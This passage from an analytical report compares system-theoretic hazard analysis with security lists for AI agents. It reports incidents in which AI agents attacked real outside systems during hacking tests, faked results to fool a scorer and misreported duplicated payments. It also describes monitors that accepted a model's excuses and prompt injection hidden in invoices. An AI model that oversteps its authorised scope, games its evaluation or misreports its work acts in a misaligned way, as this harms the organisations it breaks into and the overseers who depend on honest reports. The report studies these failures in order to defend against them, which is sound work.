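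No outsider has tested that claim. OpenAI chose the dates the METR investigators could examine, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. The account of the missed June alert also comes from OpenAI, but it is easier to believe because it makes the company look worse.

### Claude and the supposed simulation

Anthropic's incidents involved single agents in hacking exercises built by a partner company, Irregular. The instructions described a fictional scenario, named a target machine and stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. That incident dated from January, so Anthropic took about seven months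 to learn of it.

In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed that the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too simple. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to find out what would have stopped them.

| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What it did | What the reruns showed |
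|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was in a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Stronger signs of reality made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | It attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
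| Internal research model | It was in a copy of the entire internet | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | It continued the attack in most reruns |

These differences matter when choosing a remedy. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but wrong to think it had permission to attack. The instructions did not state which systems were part of the exercise, so a clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that attack. Better information alone would be a weak remedy for Mythos 5's behaviour, which is harder to explain by a wrong process model. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and that it was reckless about possible harm.

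This also shows that it is risky to fill in an STPA loss scenario from a model's own explanation. An analyst who read only what Mythos 5 wrote would have recorded "believes it is in a simulation" and recommended clearer signs that the environment was real. In the reruns, clearer signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did.

Anthropic later tested several of its newer monitoring systems on the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's explanation that its surroundings were simulated. Feedback is much less useful when it depends on the judgement it is meant to check. A record of outgoing network traffic would have shown the open connection regardless of what the model wrote.

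#### The human operators' mistake

The people running the exercises also had a wrong process model, since they believed there was no internet connection. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* mentions a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another party, presumably Irregular. When one company writes the instructions and another builds the environment, each can assume the other has checked the connection. An analyst drawing the control structure would therefore need to assign someone to check the connection and include a signal showing that it is closed.

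Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so isolation is the obvious first fix, but it would not be enough in every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

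The fourth Anthropic incident also has something in common with the impossible tasks at OpenAI. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In control terms, the agent lacked a safe command for a situation its designers should have expected. An assessor can look for this gap by asking what the agent can do when it can't finish, because a persistent agent will probably continue if its only other option is to fail.

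Anthropic's safety tests before release did not reveal any of this because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so the 30% might reflect either recklessness or a correct judgement that nobody could get hurt.

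### Which list entries would have helped?

CWE would have been most useful to Hugging Face. The agents got in partly through flaws in how its servers handled uploaded datasets, and CWE covers many flaws in handling untrusted input. An assessor at OpenAI could also have used it to examine the software service. But the agents combined flaws with exposed passwords and existing permissions, and OpenAI warns that such routes "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". An assessor also couldn't use CWE to explain why an agent given a puzzle would attack a company that wasn't part of it.

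ATLAS is an awkward fit because it describes attacks on AI systems, whereas here the AI systems did the attacking. The security company Trend Micro notes that accidental risk often comes from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique. These incidents were accidents for OpenAI and Anthropic but attacks for the organisations whose systems the agents entered, so ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer systems, suits the victims better. Neither catalogue would have prompted an assessor at an AI company to treat the company's own model as the adversary, but an assessor who did so could use either one to ask which techniques the model could carry out. OpenAI now plans to have its models regularly attack its research environments for this purpose.

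OWASP had published its agentic list seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and three of its entries come close to what happened.

The entry on insecure communication between agents helps least of the three, because it covers forged or altered messages, and most of the messages on the board were genuine. An assessor could have confirmed that OpenAI's official collaboration tool verified every sender and still missed the board, because the danger was that the agents could communicate at all.

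The entry on cascading failures fits better, since agents on the board passed the mistaken belief about the scorer on to newcomers. It could have prompted an assessor to list everything the agents shared and ask how one agent's mistake might reach the others. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so an assessor who trusted the design documents could just as easily have marked the entry as not applicable.

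"Rogue Agents" is the strongest candidate, at least in one interpretation. Snyk, a security company, explains in its training course *Rogue agents* that each action can look reasonable while the overall pattern does harm, so rules that check actions one at a time can miss the problem. For example, downloading a package and leaving a note in a shared folder are both harmless on their own.

An assessor who understood the entry this way could have asked OpenAI who watches for patterns across thousands of runs, who can stop all the runs of one test, and how quickly. OpenAI is only now building tools to find and halt tests by type across the company. The entry could therefore have helped OpenAI end the attack sooner even if nobody had predicted the message board, which counts in the list's favour.

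OWASP's example of rogue agents, though, would probably have led an assessor to test agents individually. Its announcement of the list cites the Replit deletion, which involved one agent. But METR believes that the OpenAI group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. For Claude, testing one agent would have been enough, but the heading doesn't suggest which test was missing. It would have been more useful to ask what the model would do if the sentence "you have no internet access" turned out to be false.

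### Taxonomies built from transcripts

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues developed their categories from 150 transcripts of agents working together on tasks such as programming, rather than starting from attacks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. Expert annotators who applied the categories separately agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.20 for OWASP's vote and incident record.

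None of the 14 failures requires an attacker, so this approach avoids one important limit of security lists. The categories are also specific enough to guide a search. For example, someone reviewing a team of coding agents can check whether one agent withheld information that another needed, or whether any agent verified the final program.

But these categories come from studies of systems in which agents were supposed to cooperate and failure meant not completing the task. At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to work separately, and the harm came from how well they cooperated. They shared discoveries freely, and METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. "Withholding information" and "ignoring another agent's input" are failures in a programming team, but on the message board they would have reduced the harm. The taxonomy's entry for disobeying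 the task specification fits each attacking agent, but applying it to 700 transcripts one by one would produce the same label 700 times without showing that the agents had acted together.

Monitoring systems face the same difficulty. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, worried that harmful coordination may not be visible in any single transcript. METR could reconstruct the coordination because OpenAI had also provided the contents of the message board, which let the investigators trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. A taxonomy for groups of agents would therefore need records of what passes between them, including through unintended channels.

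Transcripts can also be wrong. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained faked results that agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so METR relied on AI agents to read them. It used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

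Those AI readers made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One missed a large amount of data. Another described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR found that the model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. Cemri and colleagues also focused on what agents wrote, but the Mythos 5 reruns show that this can be far from what would change an agent's behaviour. To find out what would change it, researchers have to rerun the agent under altered conditions, as Anthropic did.

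## What has systems analysis found in AI, and where does it fall short?

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis of how AI companies control the coding agents they use internally. They found that companies publicly describe ways to pause a model but do not identify who may order the pause. That same month, OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue despite an alert.

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They could follow the usual steps in all three, with some adaptations for opaque models and unpredictable output. They based their account of the benefits on their own experience doing the analyses, so the study is better evidence that STPA is usable than that it finds more than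 other methods.

### Who can stop an internal coding agent?

Carlucci and colleagues began with STECA, which looks for missing parts in a plan. They combined safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports and laws to describe one generic company. They then recorded 21 relationships between a controller and whatever it controls, and found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. Four duties had no named owner:

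- deciding what the model may access, and updating that policy as its access grows;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work to a weaker but trusted one, when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

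The companies also describe software that limits which commands an agent can run or confines it to a restricted environment, but they don't say who writes the software's rules. Exceptions to those rules could therefore accumulate for months while every safeguard worked as configured.

Carlucci and colleagues also note that a named executive can let a model into internal use before its audit is complete, but they found nobody with the authority to narrow its use again. The second point is somewhat overstated, because their own table gives the same executive power over "scaling decisions", including restrictions on the scope of deployment. The documents still don't identify who can withdraw a model already in use when something goes wrong.

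#### Why the security lists don't ask

CWE covers flaws in products, ATLAS covers attackers' actions, and the OWASP lists cover risks in applications, so a missing decision-maker falls outside all of them. The problem lies in the company, which could lack a decision-maker even if its software had no flaws and nobody was attacking it. An assessor who read OWASP's "Rogue Agents" entry could go on to ask who can stop an agent, but they would have to think of that question themselves.

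Analysts using STECA ask who is responsible for what, as any competent management auditor would, but they ask it about every command and also ask what information the person giving the command receives. That is how they noticed that no one was responsible for writing the rules behind a well-described safeguard.

These findings concern public documents, not practice, so they may make a company look worse than it is. The generic company could also make matters look better than they are, because the combined description includes a control even if only one developer describes it and the others may not have it. To learn whether a particular company has these gaps, someone would have to repeat the analysis with its internal documents.

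#### Late commands and gradual drift

For the STPA part, the analysts defined six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. One unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done damage. The order could be late because the alert waited in a queue or because the company's decision procedure took too long.

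According to the published figures, people review flagged sessions about 30 minutes after the agent finishes. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds (a modest rate, assumed for illustration) would issue 180 commands in 30 minutes. A control that works perfectly in theory may therefore be useless against actions that the company can't reverse.

The FRAM analysis asked what could go wrong when everyone does their work acceptably. It produced four patterns:

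- Permissions, alert thresholds and review rules may loosen together, because the same pressure to work faster affects them all.
- When the company upgrades its model, monitoring tuned to the old one may be out of date overnight.
- As agents write more of the tests and documentation, their biases can become part of the standard for judging new code.
- Reviewers who read an agent's explanation of its code may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

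None of these patterns requires an attacker or a broken part, and none would show up in a test of the model alone. They are still hypotheses, but a company could test the last one with few resources by giving two groups of reviewers code with the same planted faults and withholding the agent's explanation from one group.

OpenAI's missed alert resembles the gap over who can pause a model but only weakly confirms it, because OpenAI does not attribute the delay to confusion about who could stop the run. OpenAI's later rule on when staff should pause an activity is the kind of instruction the analysts had looked for.

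### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Findings about authority lead to changes in how a company is organised. Doshi and colleagues instead used STPA to write rules that software can enforce on an agent. For the calendar agent that told colleagues about a medical appointment, their analysis gives two requirements: emails about a calendar change must not include private information unless the user allows it, and everyone at a meeting must be told promptly when it moves.

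Because a language model may break such requirements, the researchers translated each into a condition on tool calls. Under the privacy condition, an email must contain nothing that is private to someone other than its recipient. The notification condition requires the agent to send one email to every attendee immediately after each change to an event. A separate program would check both conditions before allowing a call.

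To apply the first rule, that program needs information about which data is private. The researchers propose labeling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

The evaluation used a logical model of the system, written in a language called Alloy. The Alloy software checks every sequence of steps up to a set length for any that break a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

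This shows that the two rules are compatible and together prevent the leak in the model. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. They also had not shown that the labels would be right. If a user typed a diagnosis into a field marked public, the rules would let it through.

The harder problem is that an agent reads its calendar before it writes an email, and anything it has read can influence what it writes. The strictest policy the researchers mention would block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a conflict, so that policy would also block the notifications that the other rule requires. The researchers suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, which seems more promising but depends on correctly identifying which ones are unrelated.

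The proposal is also limited to agents with one narrow task, because it's hard to write precise requirements for a general assistant, so it fits a calendar agent better than Replit's coding agent. It is also fairly weak evidence for STPA. The researchers describe deriving losses from people's values and requirements from those losses, but they don't describe drawing a control structure or asking the four questions about each command. A developer who thought hard about privacy might have written the same rules without STPA.

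### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The closest thing to a fair test of STPA comes from engineering, where researchers have compared it with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and traces back the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the system's parts, identifies how each could fail and works out the consequences.

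#### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three teams of seven. Each team used all three methods, each on a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system, so there were three reports for each method. Teams had two hours of training in each method, then two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

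| Average per session | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements that the teams reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The teams wrote significantly more requirements with STPA than with either older method, but also took significantly longer. The extra time doesn't explain the whole difference, because they still wrote about 10% more requirements per hour with STPA than with FMEA, and about 45% more than with fault trees. They also used nearly all of the two hours with STPA, so some teams might have found more with more time.

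It is less clear that they found more dangers. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row of the table "recall", which normally means the share of real problems found. But the three shares add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods led to the same requirement, which is unlikely for a set of train doors, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figure therefore measures how many requirements each team wrote. A team that split one danger into three requirements would have scored higher than one that covered it in a single requirement.

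The second row avoids that problem, and there STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to seven points. But the researchers took part of their classification of types from Leveson's book on STPA, which may have favoured her method. They also had an interest in the result, because they had built XSTAMPP, a software platform for doing STPA.

#### A car that brakes by itself

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared the hazards identified with each method. Both analyses covered a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA. Beer, who had experience with safety-critical systems, then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at the earlier results.

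Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA, and Beer found 21 with FMEA. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each matched two entries in Beer's table. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. (A diagram in the paper gives 9 instead of 11, apparently because it subtracts 13 from 22.) The researchers concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results".

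Each analyst found hazards that the other missed. Three of those found only with STPA were false signals that made the car brake when it had no reason to. Analysts using STPA ask when giving a command would be dangerous, which leads naturally to hazards like these. The hazards found only with FMEA included a failure to switch back to manual braking and an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. For the hazards that both analysts found, STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed and missing messages between components.

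Each method had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the analyst. Beer may have thought of the attacker because of his experience rather than FMEA. But Sulaman and colleagues did not develop STPA, and they point out that many of the earlier comparisons favouring it came from people who did. In one of those comparisons, Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from two official analyses.

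The two studies count against the STPA handbook's claim that STPA had beaten the older methods in every comparison, at lower cost. By the time the handbook came out in 2018, a published experiment had found that STPA took longer, and a published case study had found that it missed eight hazards. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that STPA finds some dangers the older methods miss, especially in the way commands and messages interact. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* similarly concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis for systems that depend heavily on software.

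#### Comparisons with security lists

None of these studies compares STPA with OWASP's lists, ATLAS or CWE on the same AI system. Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of a model's abilities and behaviour would miss their findings, but they did not run any such tests. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson and Glomsrud, 2018) comes closer to security. It compares STPA and STPA-Sec with two other ways of analysing accidents and attacks together, but those are also step-by-step methods rather than published lists of known problems. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* reports that only a few empirical studies have compared methods that combine safety and security analysis.

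The case for using STPA on AI agents alongside a security list is therefore indirect. It rests on the kinds of question analysts ask when they use STPA, on its record in engineering, and on incidents, such as the Replit deletion, that an analyst can explain well afterwards. A trial of assessors with and without a list could test this case directly by adding a group that uses STPA. Every group would need the same number of hours. Otherwise, the STPA group might do better only because it had more time.

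### Where STPA falls short

#### Different analysts get different results

Analysts have to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other people with the same documents would draw a different structure and find different hazards. They argue that STPA makes these judgements visible, so others can check them. For example, they disclose that they dropped a FRAM pattern about an agent smuggling out data because it seemed unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed, so a reader who distrusts those safeguards can restore the pattern.

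This reply works for judgements that someone wrote down, but it's weaker for omissions, since a reviewer can easily overlook the same missing controller the analyst did. Having two teams do the analysis separately would be a better check, and the overlap between their results would show how large the problem is.

#### The work grows quickly

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 commands. Asking four questions about each command can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four kinds of cause for each action can produce 320 loss scenarios. This growth is proportional to the number of commands, not exponential as the paper says, because each new command can add as many as 16 scenarios. That is still a lot of work for a team that adds tools to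 its agent every month.

Collecting the information can take longer than the analysis. For the insulin system, the 2024 study involved monthly meetings with researchers for eight months. The image generator analysis involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Most companies would find that much work hard to justify for an office assistant.

Sulaman and colleagues report that Fleming's group defends STPA by arguing that an analyst can stop looking for finer causes after finding a measure that prevents the hazard, whereas someone using FMEA has to list the failures of every part first. For example, if a permission layer blocks every unapproved deletion, analysts don't need to work out every reason an agent might attempt one. Sulaman and Beer also spent about the same time on their two analyses, although they did not measure it precisely. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman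 describes the effort as moderate. The extra effort may therefore be smaller for people who already know the method than it was for the students.

#### No ranking by likelihood

STPA has no step for estimating how likely or severe each hazard is, but FMEA does. In Beer's version of FMEA, the analyst scores severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores. The failure to return to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, which put it at the top of the table.

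Such a score can also mislead. The attack in which someone impersonates a measuring device scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, despite the same severity, because Beer judged it very improbable. Sulaman and colleagues use this case to warn against relying on the score. While the probability that a valve sticks doesn't usually change overnight, the probability of an attack can if someone publishes instructions for it.

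Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because public documents don't contain the necessary frequencies, and they thought estimates would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a company, who can see its incident records. That is reasonable, but a team with 320 scenarios still has to decide which to address first. It can sort them by the size of the loss and by how many scenarios a single fix would block, neither of which requires a probability.

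#### Little knowledge of attacks

Analysts using STPA have to learn about attacks from other sources, and the two analyses of the braking system show how this can matter. Sulaman's analysis attributed incorrect sensor signals to faulty equipment and corrupted messages, while in Beer's entry an attacker sent the false signal. These causes call for different defences. A second sensor helps if the first one breaks, but an attacker who can impersonate one device may be able to impersonate two.

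Many limits on permissions, such as a limit on deletions, work whatever the cause of the problem, but not every safeguard does. A monitor that catches honest mistakes may miss an agent that is trying to deceive it, and a defender has to know something about deception to tell the difference. FRAM is even weaker at dealing with deception because, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly.

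#### Agents can change the diagram

The connections in an STPA diagram of an aircraft rarely change in flight, but OpenAI's agents created a message board that no designer had planned and began giving each other orders. Internal coding agents, the controlled process here, can also read the code of the safeguards that control them and could try to modify it, according to the company documents behind the STECA analysis.

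Barrett and colleagues say their adaptation of STPA does not yet fully address systems that modify their own training, systems with no single controller, or systems where people and AI share control. They consider it an open question whether the adaptation would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

An analyst can partly answer this objection by treating the diagram as something to protect, with constraints such as "Agents must not communicate outside approved channels." Network records can show whether that constraint holds, and the analyst can redraw the diagram when it differs from the actual traffic. This works for channels that leave a trace, but it would be much harder to notice agents coordinating through comments in code that they are all supposed to edit.

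### Can language models do the analysis?

Much of STPA consists of asking the same few questions hundreds of times, so the work suits a language model. In the method of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure. A model then uses a picture of the structure to draft up to 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios at a time. An engineer removes the bad ones.

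One paper reports that GPT-4o was highly accurate on an example from the STPA handbook. The handbook has been freely available online since 2018, so GPT-4o may have seen the worked answers during training. According to the paper, Diemert and Weber had earlier found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct, and another group had found about half. Today's models are considerably stronger and would probably score higher.

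An engineer still has to check the scenarios a model drafts. At five minutes each, reviewing 320 scenarios would take about 27 hours. The engineer must also look for scenarios the model left out, which is harder than judging the ones it drafted. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to draft loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

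A program that drafts safety analyses can cause harm if engineers rely on it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to their own tool. The controllers included the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer who can override those checks. The hazards included an unlogged request to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis. The last is prompt injection, the first entry on OWASP's list. A reader relying on that list would more easily have missed the other two.

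The researchers turned the hazards into eight rules for the tool, such as keeping a record of every request. They then included these rules in the instructions for two strong models and had the models analyse the tool. They reported that the models "recovered" all eight, but this doesn't show that the models could have found the rules on their own. Runs in which two weaker models received no rules are better evidence. Those models found between four and five of the eight on average, compared with three when the rules were in their instructions.

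A separate set of 21 rules about the quality of the analysis worked better. They include not inventing safety standards and considering all four ways a command can be unsafe. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to make the tool break such rules and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. No outside safety engineers scored the answers, so the result shows that the model followed the researchers' rules but doesn't establish that its analyses were good.

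The number of unsafe control actions varied widely between models. Tetteh and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same descriptions of a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The study had no human expert analysis for comparison, so nobody knows whether GPT-4o missed most of the problems or Claude Sonnet 4 included many unnecessary entries.

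The gap probably arose before either model analysed what could go wrong. The tool automatically creates four entries for each command in the control structure, and the model has to fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. When the models analysed the tool itself, GPT-4o's analysis had 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4's had 248, which correspond to 12 and 62 commands. Software can guarantee that a model addresses all four entries for every listed command, but it can't guarantee that the model has listed the right commands. An engineer with little time should therefore check the control structure first, because the tool creates no entries for a missing command.

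## How can one assessment use both?

Security lists fit best into STPA at the step where the analyst writes loss scenarios. By then the analyst knows which commands would be dangerous and has to explain how each could occur. The lists contain known ways an attacker could cause them.

*Mission Aware* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) proposed this order for systems that combine software with physical equipment, such as connected cars, and tried it on a military drone's reconnaissance mission. The people responsible for the mission first say which outcomes they can't accept. Analysts use STPA-Sec to find the commands and parts that matter to those outcomes, then search CWE, CVE and CAPEC (MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns) for ways to attack those parts. This can save a lot of reading, although the researchers acknowledge that in the worst case every part of a system matters to its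 mission.

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the search for security flaws in medical devices that use machine learning. An engineer supplies the control structure, which for an insulin-dosing system shows a glucose meter sending readings to a phone, the phone passing them to a model in the cloud, and the model returning a dose. The tool finds technologies such as Bluetooth in the devices' documents and looks up the ten most recent matching CVE records. A language model then picks out the flaws that would let an attacker feed in false readings and drafts the attack step by step.

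In trials on five devices, 63.2% of the vulnerabilities the tool retrieved were relevant, so an engineer would have to discard more than a third. That figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the tool missed, and a search limited to the ten newest records probably misses older flaws. The tool also considers only attacks, so a worn sensor that could cause the same wrong dose would not appear in any scenario.

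The order of work matters for the same reason. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of hazard analysis for road vehicles, warns that considering only known shortcomings could greatly narrow what STPA finds. An analyst should therefore write the scenarios that involve no attacker before opening any list.

### An agent that pays invoices

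A hypothetical furniture maker uses two AI agents to pay its suppliers. The matching agent reads invoices that arrive by email, using a plug-in that turns scans into text, and compares each invoice with the company's orders. If the two match, it approves the invoice. It also updates the file of suppliers' bank details. The payment agent looks up the account number in that file and sends the money through the bank's payment tool. A finance officer can suspend payments to a supplier, and phones suppliers to confirm any change to their bank details.

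The company wants to avoid two losses: paying money it doesn't owe, and paying a supplier so late that deliveries stop. The second is easy to forget, but if the assessment left it out, an agent that never paid anyone would look safe. The matching hazards are that money leaves the account for a recipient the company doesn't owe, and that a due invoice stays unpaid.

Four commands are enough for the example: hold a supplier, change an account number, approve an invoice and pay an invoice. Asking STPA's four questions about each gives sixteen questions. Three of the answers are:

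- **U1:** The payment agent pays an invoice that the bank has already paid or is still processing.
- **U2:** The payment agent pays a supplier before the officer has finished checking a change to its bank details.
- **U3:** The matching agent approves an invoice for goods that have not arrived.

U1 could happen if the bank's tool times out. The payment agent checks the list of recent payments, doesn't find the payment and pays again. A few minutes later, the first payment goes through as well.

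In a scenario for U2, a supplier announces a new account by email and the matching agent updates the file at once. The officer plans to phone the supplier that afternoon, but the control structure has no signal to alert the payment agent that a check is under way, so the payment agent finds a normal-looking account number and pays.

U3 could arise because the two agents rely on each other. The matching agent compares prices and quantities with the order but leaves checking the delivery to the payment agent, which makes the final decision. The payment agent treats the matching agent's approval as proof that the goods arrived. Each does its own job correctly, but nobody checks the warehouse records.

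A loss scenario can also begin with a correct command. For example, the agent might send one valid payment request and the network might deliver it twice. Raeisdanaei and colleagues note that only two of STPA's four subtypes of loss scenario link explicitly to an unsafe control action.

### Adding known attacks

The analyst then uses the lists to work out how somebody could cause each unsafe control action on purpose. For U2, OWASP's entry on prompt injection and the corresponding ATLAS technique suggest an invoice with hidden text stating that the officer has confirmed a new account. The supply chain entries suggest a compromised plug-in that changes the account number while reading a scan. The entry on excessive agency leads the analyst to ask why the matching agent can edit bank details at all.

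Some entries will match none of the unsafe control actions. The analyst shouldn't discard these straight away, because they may point to a missing loss. OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure matches nothing in the example so far, but invoices contain prices that a competitor would like to see. The analyst should add the disclosure of those prices as a loss, then go back to the control structure to see who can read the invoices and where their contents can go.

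The table sorts eight problems by which approach would probably reveal them. It is an illustration, not evidence, because the example was designed to contain all eight.

| Problem | Raised by | What prompts the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an invoice | Lists | Prompt injection |
| The matching agent has permissions it doesn't need | Lists | Excessive agency |
| A compromised plug-in alters account numbers | Lists | Supply chain |
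| A second payment after a timeout | STPA | When would giving the payment command be unsafe? |
| Payment while the officer is checking new bank details | STPA | When would the payment come too early? |
| Two agents each rely on the other's approval | STPA | What does each agent believe the other has checked? |
| An agent pays a large invoice without a person's approval | Both | Excessive agency; when would giving the command be unsafe? |
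| The officer releases a bad payment because the agent's summary looks reliable | Both | Human-agent trust; what feedback does the officer receive? |

A thorough reader of the lists could get further. CWE-837, for instance, describes software that fails to stop a one-time action from being repeated, which fits the second payment well. But an assessor would have to find it among more than 900 entries, and is much more likely to do so after thinking of the timeout.

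### Turning scenarios into tests

Each scenario should become a test with a matched control, a copy of the system that differs only in the suspected cause. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows how to do this for the timeout, using simulated services in which requests fail in controlled ways. An agent sees the same timeout whether the service never carried out the request, carried it out but lost the reply, or is still working on it. The first case tests whether the agent gives up and leaves the invoice unpaid, and the other two test whether it pays twice.

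When told to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs in which the service had finished and only the reply was missing, because they checked the records first and saw that the work was done. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the records did not show the action yet.

Li proves that better checking can't solve this problem on its own. Suppose the agent finds no payment and must decide whether to send another. If the bank never received the request, the agent has to pay again or the supplier gets nothing. If the bank is still processing the request, paying again means the supplier gets paid twice. Until the first payment appears, the agent sees the same thing in both cases, so any rule that makes it pay again in the first case also makes it pay again in the second.

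Waiting works if the bank guarantees a maximum processing time Δ and its list of payments is never more than λ out of date. The agent can then check safely after waiting Δ + λ. If the bank guarantees processing within 30 minutes and its list is at most 2 minutes out of date, the agent would wait 32 minutes. But few services publish such a guarantee.

The more practical solution is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request is repeated, so the service carries it out only once. When Li let every action accept a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. The furniture maker should therefore have the payment tool, not the agent, create the key from the supplier and invoice number. That would also stop an attacker from using a hidden instruction to have the same invoice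 paid twice, but not from sending a false invoice with a new number.

An assessor still has to check that the tool requires the key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports that the agent payment protocol ACP requires a key in its ordinary web interface, but not in the version that agents use through the Model Context Protocol. The researchers constructed a valid request that completes a purchase but contains no key, and in their formal model, replaying such a request could repeat the payment.

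The test has to check the bank's ledger rather than the agent's report, because agents in Li's experiment reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

#### Testing causes separately and together

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) offers a good pattern for the rest of the tests. Lia and Dipta took 618 everyday tasks, such as changing the password of a payment app, and planted hazards in the agent's surroundings. Each task had a version with no hazard, others with a single hazard, and one with every hazard that suited the task. The hazards were hidden instructions, a request from someone with no authority to change the task, a prompt to alter an unrelated app, and an error that left the result of an action unclear. Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with every suitable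 hazard.

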